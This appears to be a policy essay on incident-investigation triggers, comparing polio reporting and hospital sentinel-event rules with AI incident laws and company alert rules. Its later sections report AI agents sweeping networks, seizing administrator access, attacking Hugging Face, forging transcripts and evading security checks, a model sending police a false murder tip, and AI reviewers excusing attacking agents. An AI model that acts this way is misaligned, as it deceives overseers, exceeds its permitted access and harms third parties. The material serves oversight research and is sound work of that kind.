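
A statistical threshold is crossed only after several events. For some kinds of event that is too late, so health agencies and hospitals require an investigation after a single event.

### Why one event can be enough

One event is enough to justify an investigation when it almost never has an innocent cause. Smallpox no longer circulates anywhere, so a single confirmed case would mean that the virus had escaped from a laboratory or that someone had released it. Officials would learn little by waiting for a second case, and the disease could spread in the meantime. If cases of an infection double every week, there will be eight times as many after three weeks.

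Other events matter because they reveal a broken safeguard. A surgeon who cuts into the wrong knee may do little lasting damage, but several checks must have failed before the operation began, and the same failures could cause another patient to lose a healthy kidney.

The cost of an investigation matters too. An investigation is worth opening when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the event has a serious cause the investigation would find, *L* is the loss this would prevent, and *C* is the cost of investigating. Suppose an investigation takes five working days and a missed hazard would cost 1,000. The team should investigate whenever *p* is above 0.5%. A team that is 95% sure its harness is at fault is still ten times above that level. Its confidence may be justified, but it is no reason to skip the investigation, which is why a trigger applies whatever the team believes about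 the cause.

### Diseases that doctors must report

In the United States, state laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases to the health department, which then investigates. States notify the CDC within four hours of the most urgent ones, such as smallpox, and within 24 hours of others, such as measles. Under the International Health Regulations, governments have 24 hours after assessing a case to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even one case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza.

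The polio rule is especially useful for AI teams because it requires doctors to report a symptom instead of a diagnosis. WHO's case definition covers any child under 15 with acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden floppy weakness of the limbs, and a person of any age whom a doctor suspects of having polio. Health workers must investigate within 48 hours of the report. They collect two stool samples, at least a day apart and within 14 days of the start of the paralysis, and a laboratory tests them for the virus. The investigation ends with a formal classification of the case.

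Nearly all of these children turn out to have something other than polio. A doctor who is sure of that from the start must still report the case, so the doctor's own diagnosis can't stop the investigation. WHO also uses the non-polio cases to check that the system works. There should be at least one a year for every 100,000 children under 15, and WHO takes a district's reporting none as a sign that it is missing cases.

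Investigating a single case can reveal a wider outbreak, as it did in New York State in 2022. That summer, an unvaccinated young man in Rockland County became paralysed, and laboratories identified a poliovirus descended from an oral vaccine. Only about one in 2,000 infections with this type of virus causes paralysis, so one patient suggested that many people had been infected. Link-Gelles and colleagues (2022) describe how officials then tested stored sewage samples and found the virus in more than one county, including in samples from before the man fell ill. A rule that required two or more paralysed patients would not have triggered an investigation, because there was only one.

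But doctors often fail to report. Doyle, Glynn and Groseclose (2002) reviewed American studies and found that doctors and laboratories reported from 9% to 99% of cases, depending mostly on the disease. The average was 79% for AIDS, tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases, which had well-funded programmes, and 49% for all other diseases. The law required reporting for both groups, so the requirement alone does not explain the difference.

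Polio cases have fallen by more than 99% since 1988, mostly because of vaccination. Nobody can say how many cases the reporting rule prevented. It helped vaccinators know where to go, which suggests that a rule that triggers an investigation is most valuable when somebody is ready to act on the findings.

### Sentinel events in American hospitals

Under the Joint Commission's policy on sentinel events, the deaths and severe harms described earlier, the hospital where the event happened must investigate it. Within 45 business days, the hospital must produce an analysis of the underlying causes, focused on systems more than on individual blame, and a plan for who will change what, by when, and how the hospital will measure whether the change worked. The hospital must do this analysis whether or not it reports the event to the Joint Commission, which encourages reporting but does not require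 it.

In 2017, the Joint Commission repeated an estimate that hospitals report fewer than 2% of these events to it. The inspector general of the US health department (2012) also found that hospitals' own incident systems had captured only about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients, partly because staff misunderstood what counted as harm. Even a strict rule cannot make a hospital investigate an event that its staff did not recognise.

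The investigations are often shallow. Hibbert and colleagues (2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 root-cause analyses in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated 8% as strong, meaning likely to work without relying on people's memory or vigilance, and 48% as weak. They found no strong recommendations in 72% of the analyses. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 analyses from one American medical centre and found that training was the most common remedy. The same types of event kept happening, even after several analyses.

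Hospitals have reasons to prefer weak remedies such as retraining staff, which is cheaper, quicker and easier to record as finished than redesigning a ward. An AI team with the same kind of rule could satisfy it by adding a sentence to a prompt after every incident.

The policy has also had a clear success. In its first two years, the Joint Commission reviewed ten deaths from mistakes with potassium chloride, a drug that stops the heart if injected undiluted. Eight involved the concentrated form, and in six of those eight, staff had mistaken it for another drug. A hospital that looked only at its own case might have blamed a careless nurse. By comparing the cases, the Joint Commission saw that the wards had all kept the concentrate in stock, a pattern that no single hospital's investigation could have found. In 1998 it advised hospitals to remove the concentrate from wards, a remedy that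 doesn't depend on anyone being careful.

Evidence on whether harm fell overall is mixed. Landrigan and colleagues (2010) reviewed records from ten hospitals in North Carolina and found about 25 harms per 100 admissions, with no significant improvement from 2002 to 2007. US veterans' hospitals must investigate serious events, and Neily and colleagues (2011) found that their reports of surgery on the wrong patient or body part, and similar errors, fell from 3.21 to 2.4 a month. But those hospitals had also begun training surgical teams, and staff may have reported a smaller share of errors. Eldridge and colleagues (2022) found that harmful events among American heart attack patients fell from 218 to 139 per 1,000 hospital stays between 2010 and 2019. Many other things changed in those years, and the study did not test the effect of mandatory investigations.

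It is therefore reasonable to think that mandatory investigations help when they lead to strong remedies, but there is no good estimate of how much. Nobody has randomly assigned hospitals to investigate or not, and the voluntary reports are too incomplete to show a trend.

### Incident rules for AI

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. The table shows their main provisions as of December 2026.

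| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen or altered models or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | The same | Death or serious harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
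| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's involvement |
| Investigation required | No | No | Yes, under the voluntary code |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Two of the four kinds require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Only the fourth can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

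A California report must contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the current state code as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The developer does not have to explain the cause. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours.

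New York copied the definition but changed when the deadline starts to run. According to New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) contrasts this with California, where the duty applies only once an incident has definitely taken place. In California, a team that accepts a convenient explanation and never concludes that an incident occurred can argue that its deadline never started, while in New York it would also have to argue that it didn't know enough to reasonably believe one had.

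The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The definition of a serious incident in the table comes from DLA Piper (2025). A code of practice sets out the details. Companies can sign it to show that they comply, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so.

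The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the only one of these texts that requires an investigation. Signatories must look into the causes and effects of a serious incident. They have two days to send a first report about disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines also apply when signatories only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model was the cause. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

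The final report must include a root-cause analysis covering what the model produced, the inputs that led to it and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. But a near miss alone does not require a report. This is a large omission because hospitals and AI companies learn about most weaknesses from near misses.

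California's approach is almost the reverse of the Joint Commission's, since Californian developers must report but need not investigate, while American hospitals must investigate but need not report. A team that doesn't investigate can simply report its first explanation, and findings that go unreported stay with people who may prefer that explanation. The analyses of the potassium chloride deaths were useful because someone had access to them and the authority to compare them.

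### Would the alert of June 27 have counted?

When OpenAI's responders assessed the alert of June 27, 2026, they knew about the port sweep and the agents' misuse of Artifactory, but not that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before. Any rule requiring an investigation would have had to rely on what the responders knew at the time.

SB 53 was in force, and it covers unreleased models because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. But the alert almost certainly did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody had been hurt, so only the clause on deception could have applied. A port sweep is not obviously deceptive, and the responders had no evidence that the agents were trying to mislead OpenAI. Even if that clause had applied, the exception for tests probably would not have protected the company, since ExploitGym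 was designed to elicit hacking of assigned targets, and Artifactory was not one of them.

The later attack on Hugging Face may not have met the law's requirement for a report either. A model carried out the cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, one of the behaviours the law associates with catastrophic risk, but the known damage was far below a billion dollars. The best argument for a report would be the finding by METR and Redwood Research, mentioned by The Next Web, that agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. A lawyer could argue that this was deception, but another could respond that the checks at Hugging Face did not belong to the developer.

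The RAISE Act was not in force in June, but it would have led to the same result because it uses the same definition. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 might have led to a different result. It also covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical controls, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The agents' message board would fit the first description quite well, although OpenAI could have disputed the evidence of risk. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced that text with California's definition.

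The European code comes closest, because its five-day reporting deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches that a company only reasonably suspects. Agents moving through a network they were not supposed to use should at least raise that suspicion. But the deadline applies only to serious incidents, and on June 27 there was no sign of serious harm to people, property or infrastructure. The argument for a report would have been stronger by July 5, when responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory.

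There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers the main model. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that reproduces the law, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Next Web therefore argues that the reporting duties may not apply to the internal research model that did most of the damage. But the European Commission's *Recital 115* calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. If GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model in the attack, was already on the market, the Act might cover its part even if it doesn't cover the rest.

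Regulators have started to test these limits. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and demanded more, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Formal investigations could open in December 2026, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

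So none of the three laws would clearly have required OpenAI to do anything on June 27. Lawmakers had a reason to draw the definitions narrowly: if companies had to report every port sweep, a small office would soon stop reading the reports, and the companies would have less time for serious cases. But narrow definitions also give companies a way to avoid reporting, because terms such as "deceptive" and "materially increased" require a judgement about the model's behaviour, and the developer makes that judgement first.

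The polio programme avoids much of this problem by using a broad definition to decide which cases to investigate and a narrow one to decide which count as polio. A law could require developers to investigate every unauthorised connection and keep a record of each investigation, but report only the cases that turn out to be serious. An inspector could then check the records for cases that the developer should have reported.

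Laws in California and New York offer a partial way to create such a rule. Both require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they handle critical incidents and models that circumvent oversight during internal use. In New York, the penalty for a developer that breaks its own framework will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that wrote a broad trigger for investigations into its framework would be legally bound to follow it, which also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

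It is too early to measure the effects of any of these laws. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain California's incident reports through records requests, and that companies can have trade secrets withheld even from legislators. California's first anonymised summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later.

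### Company rules on alerts and pauses

OpenAI's new internal rules come much closer than any of the laws to letting a single event trigger an investigation. Its August technical report describes monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

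Under the new rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to let the test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. An hour is realistic, since UK AISI stopped all its runs about that quickly after its own alert in July.

OpenAI's report leaves the decision to pause the work to the people paged, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) says that unresolved issues will pause it automatically. OpenAI is still building a system to end tests when nobody responds. It is also still listing the behaviours that staff must escalate, which will include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

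On June 27, the rule's effect would have depended on the meaning of "false positive". The alert was accurate, because agents were sweeping the network. Staff would have had to pause if the term covers only inaccurate alerts, but if it also covers alerts with an innocent explanation, "this is a cybersecurity test" would have been enough to dismiss this one. OpenAI could close this loophole by letting staff dismiss an alert only if the activity did not happen or if someone had authorised that specific activity beforehand. The rule should also state that it covers alerts from security tools, as this one was, as well as those from monitors of the agents' reasoning.

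Anthropic leaves less to judgement. By the end of August, it had introduced a classifier designed to detect agents aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A port sweep outside the assigned targets would probably have triggered it. Anthropic also asks outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to end any run that goes beyond its stated scope.

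A cybersecurity test is supposed to measure how inventively a model attacks, so if the classifier automatically stops the most inventive runs, the team may underestimate what the model can do. The team could reduce this error by counting stopped runs separately instead of as failures. Stopping a run also does not explain what happened in it. Neither company said in its August account what an investigation must produce after a stop, or who has to approve restarting the test.

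Hospitals have learned that too many alarms can be dangerous. In a 2013 warning, the Joint Commission cited estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms from bedside monitors need no action. Staff turned the volume down, switched alarms off or stopped noticing them. The Joint Commission had received 98 reports of alarm-related events over three and a half years, 80 of which resulted in death.

AI companies face the same risk. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that a person had to rule on every one they flagged. This overload may partly explain why some reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings. A 30-minute limit could make this worse if responders are paged many times a night, because the quickest way to close an alert is to call it false. The best protection is to reserve the mandatory pause for a short list of events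 that should almost never happen, and to handle the rest with statistical thresholds.

Companies also worry that mandatory pauses will slow testing and leave them less informed about their models. The pauses in 2026 were disruptive but manageable. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after taking Artifactory offline in July. Anthropic stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks after its incidents. Earlier, in April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them during the freeze.

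Most of these were broad stops, which disrupt far more work than pausing one test. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt work by type of agent or task, which would make a pause rule less disruptive to follow. If responders can stop a single test, they have less reason to argue for letting it run.

### What a reporting clock measures

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models during tests and internal use. In the case that drew most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model reached a page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

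An ambiguous instruction partly explains this. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. That ambiguity does not explain why the model invented a witness. The report also describes models that exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data, so the gap in one prompt cannot explain all the cases.

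The police received the tip on July 18, but their system flagged it as spam, so no detective followed it up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. The police said in a statement quoted by Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that such cases involve real victims and grieving families. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

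None of the three laws would have required a report about the tip, because it caused no serious harm. Even if one had, California's deadline of 15 days from discovery would have allowed a long delay. If Anthropic had found the tip 60 days after the model sent it and reported it 14 days later, it would have met the deadline, but the police would have waited 74 days. Because the deadline starts at discovery, it does not limit how long a company takes to notice an incident, which was the main problem here.

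Anthropic published its account of its July incidents a week after it began looking for them, which is fast by any of these standards. But the earliest of those incidents dated from April, according to Anthropic, and another that it found in August dated from January. A regulator looking only at the time from discovery to disclosure would have missed the months before discovery.

When a deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, a company can benefit from not looking for incidents. A company that reads every transcript will find more incidents, face more deadlines and attract more criticism than one that reads a sample. New York's "reasonable belief" standard helps when a team has the facts but avoids drawing the conclusion, not when nobody has read the transcripts.

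Regulators could start by asking when someone at the company first saw signs of the incident. California's form includes the date of the incident, and the European code includes its start and end dates, but neither includes the date of the first signs. With that date, a regulator could distinguish slow monitoring from slow reporting. For the Hugging Face attack, the regulator would also have had to ask which sign counted as the first: the sighting of the message board in May, the alert on June 27, or the credentials that responders found on July 20.

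## Studies of independent case review: what outsiders find and how far they agree

Even with a reporting deadline, the company still decides what happened and why. Independent case review gives part of that decision to outside reviewers. Medicine has relied on such reviewers for decades, and researchers have found that they agree with one another less often than people might expect from an expert panel.

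### Maternal deaths and clinical trials

In Britain's confidential enquiries into maternal deaths, hospitals do not choose which cases the reviewers see. They report every death to MBRRACE-UK, the Oxford-led group that runs the enquiries, which checks the reports against official records of births and deaths. Specialists then read the anonymised notes and judge whether the care was good and, if not, whether better care might have saved the woman. MBRRACE-UK publishes its findings every year. It cannot discipline anyone or close a ward, so staff have less reason to hide things from it.

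The enquiries have probably saved lives. They kept finding women who had died of blood clots after receiving too little preventive treatment, and in 2004 Britain's obstetricians issued a national guideline on prevention. Deaths from clots fell from 41 in 2003–2005 to 18 in 2006–2008. There was no comparison group, though, and over the same period deaths from genital tract infections rose from 18 to 26.

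A data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians reviews a clinical trial's results while the trial is still running. The committee sees results by treatment group, which the sponsor does not, and the trial's doctors and patients usually don't know who is getting the drug. The committee meets at planned intervals and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. Checking results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, so the committee may require very strong evidence, such as a p-value below 0.001, before it recommends stopping early because a drug works. The sponsor makes the final decision but would find it hard to justify ignoring the committee.

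An American trial called CAST shows how such a committee can detect harm that a treating doctor cannot. In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In 1989, the monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs after 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. A doctor who lost one of those patients could easily have attributed the death to the patient's damaged heart, since such deaths were common.

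Monitoring boards normally advise a trial's sponsor in private, but they can sometimes take concerns to someone else. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in its US trial. The monitoring board told a US government institute that the company might have used outdated data, and the institute made the concern public within a day. AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76% that week. It might have taken longer to do so if the board could have complained only to the company.

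### How often reviewers agree

Two reviewers can agree on most cases but on few of the cases that matter. Suppose each reads the notes on 100 deaths and calls 10 of them preventable. They agree that 4 were preventable and that 84 were not. Their verdicts match in 88% of cases, yet the second reviewer has confirmed only four of the ten deaths that the first called preventable. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

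κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Doctors who review real cases agree about as well as this invented pair. Thomas and colleagues (2002) had several doctors review the same 500 American hospital records. Kappa was about 0.4 for whether treatment had harmed the patient and about 0.2 for whether negligence had caused the harm. Reviewers find it harder to agree that someone was at fault than that something went wrong, and AI reviewers who have to distinguish misalignment from a mistake face the harder kind of question.

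Hayward and Hofer (2001) asked 14 trained doctors to review 111 deaths at American veterans' hospitals. When one reviewer rated a death as probably or definitely preventable, the next reviewer agreed only 16% of the time and rated it definitely not preventable 18% of the time. The unadjusted ratings suggested that about 6% of the patients would have left hospital alive with the best care. After allowing for the reviewers' disagreements and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% would have lived another three months in good cognitive health. When a verdict is rare and reviewers are inconsistent, many positive verdicts will be errors.

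Disagreement between reviewers can also hide a real pattern. In a study by Hogan and colleagues (2015), doctors reviewed 3,400 deaths at 34 English hospital trusts and judged 3.6% of them avoidable. The researchers found no significant link between a trust's share of avoidable deaths and its mortality ratio, the measure that managers and critics had argued over at Mid Staffordshire. The ratio may be a poor guide to avoidable deaths, but inconsistent reviewers would also have made a real link harder to find.

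Adding reviewers helps if they work separately. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer's rating, the reliability of the average of *n* ratings is

*nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0.4, the average of four reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.73. When *r* is 0.2, that falls to 0.5, and it takes about ten reviewers to pass 0.7. Discussion among reviewers is a poor substitute for adding more of them. Hofer and colleagues (2000) found that when pairs of doctors discussed a case, the two partners agreed more with each other, but agreement between different pairs did not improve. A panel that reaches consensus may therefore look more reliable than it is.

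Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the reviewers share, and the best-documented one comes from knowing how the case ended. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the harm changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary. The outcome had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 cases.

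Some of this may be sensible inference, because a bad outcome can suggest a mistake that is missing from the notes. But reviewers who reason this way will also fault sound care that happened to end badly. The maternal death enquiries are prone to this bias because every woman in them died, although MBRRACE-UK now also reviews the care of some women who survived serious illness.

The 28-point rise is the greater worry for AI anomalies, because most of them end harmlessly. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police went into a spam folder, and a reviewer who knows that may judge the model more leniently than one who reads only up to the point where it pressed "submit". A team can avoid this problem by ending the transcript there. Hospitals find this harder, because notes written after a death often refer to it throughout.

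### What METR wants an investigation to answer

METR published its proposal for investigating AI incidents on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR had reason to expect more such cases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR information for the report about agents working inside their companies.

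According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. It also wants them to find out whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause by checking whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it.

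Investigators would need a lot of access to answer these questions. METR asks that they be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Public records can't replace this access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that companies contribute to incident databases voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, so the databases rarely contain the information needed to identify a cause.

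### Six days at OpenAI

The day after METR published its proposal, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on much narrower terms. Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers and could ask for data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had made unavailable to its own researchers too.

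The agreement set seven questions, six of them close to questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so the outsiders could not examine how staff had interpreted the early warnings.

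Within those limits, they found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of those that joined did so mainly to learn how their test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but they believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not used such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

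A fault in the test explains part of this. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given those tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. But the instructions clearly specified the method they had to use. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined in anyway. At least one refused, calling the attack malicious. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

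The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the record showed an agent running one command when it had run another, or showed a false result. The examples the investigators found were small tests aimed at fooling the scoring program, not people. However, they could not rule out better forgeries, since a good forgery would be hard to detect.

### What the first sample left out

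The investigators might have missed the forgeries if they had stopped after the first visit, as originally planned. On that visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators doubted the set was complete and reported that they could not draw confident conclusions from it.

On the second visit, the investigators tested the set by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

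For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had used the main board during the attack. This time the investigators could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their set. With the fuller set, they found the forged commands, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also realised that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

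The first set of transcripts could mislead without anyone acting in bad faith. A search for known signs of an intrusion finds the agents that left those signs, but it can miss agents that helped prepare the intrusion. This is why it matters that hospitals don't choose which maternal deaths the enquiries review. An AI company will often have to select the transcripts because no one else can search its systems, but outsiders can still ask for a random sample and use it to measure what the company's selection missed.

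Definitions also made a large difference. A classifier that applied a strict definition found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Both figures could be right, but headlines based on them would give very different impressions.

### The dispute over independence

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their access and say whether the redactions hid anything important. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000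 worth of computing for the analysis.

Critics replied online that an investigation is not independent when the company being investigated chooses the dates and questions, edits the report and decides whether to invite the investigators back. Some wanted an investigator with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can examine a plane crash without the airline's permission.

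The investigators had conceded part of this in a footnote. They wanted to keep good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that these concerns had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions, and pointed out that OpenAI had answered their questions openly and supplied more data on request.

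The admission confirms that the pressure the critics describe is real, but it doesn't show that any finding is wrong, and the report contained plenty that was embarrassing for OpenAI. The critics have a stronger case about the questions that the agreement kept the investigators from asking, because readers can learn nothing from those, whereas they can check the answers in the report against the published evidence to some extent.

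### AI reviewers that take the agent's side

Three people could not have read the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At two million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 60 working years to read.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the attackers. These agents made obvious errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught those errors, some only after a while, and expect that others remain.

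The analysts were also too charitable, which is harder to correct. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it a routine diagnostic. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to check, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

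They saw no sign that Sol was lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. They improved the results somewhat by changing their prompts. They still believe that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though no person could have finished the work in six days.

Anthropic had a similar problem when its monitor for sabotage and reckless behaviour accepted Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated. But Anthropic found that the same type of monitor caught its other incidents, and that new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The anti-hacking safeguards it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

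Using several AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each reviewer misses a deceptive act 30% of the time, three reviewers with independent errors would all miss it only 2.7% of the time, but three copies of the same model could all accept the same excuse and miss it up to 30% of the time. The second opinion from Sol shows that asking another copy can even make the judgement worse. A reviewer from another developer, or one that sees the actions without the reasoning, is more likely to make different mistakes.

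A team can estimate how much its reviewers miss by giving them cases it already understands. The investigators accidentally ran a rough version of this test when their classifier failed to flag forged commands by PHASEONE10841, the agent that founded the message board. They knew about those forgeries from other work, so they concluded that the true number of forged transcripts was probably somewhat higher than 96.

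### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has more experience reviewing companies' arguments than their incidents. Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR has reviewed these reports since 2025, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

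METR's review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in March 2026, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the model was very low but not negligible. However, METR disagreed about how much Anthropic's alignment tests could detect. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and the tests had missed some minor misaligned behaviour that METR knew of, so they could have missed more. METR (2026) drew on its own measurements of the model and confidential material from Anthropic.

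METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. But in January, an early version of the model had broken into an outsider's machine during a test, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's statement about public use was still correct, because the test took place before the model's release. But METR was relying partly on an absence of incidents when nobody had searched for them thoroughly. Outside reviewers can correct a company's reasoning, but they too are unaware of incidents the company hasn't looked for.

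Anthropic revised this report after METR's comments, and METR reviewed both versions. The same happened with a section of the February 2026 risk report about AI that automates AI research (METR, 2026). Because METR published its review of the original version, readers can see what Anthropic first argued and what changed after criticism. If METR had published only its review of the final version, readers could have thought the argument had been sound from the start.

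The sharpest disagreement so far concerns the August 2026 report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said the speedup could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

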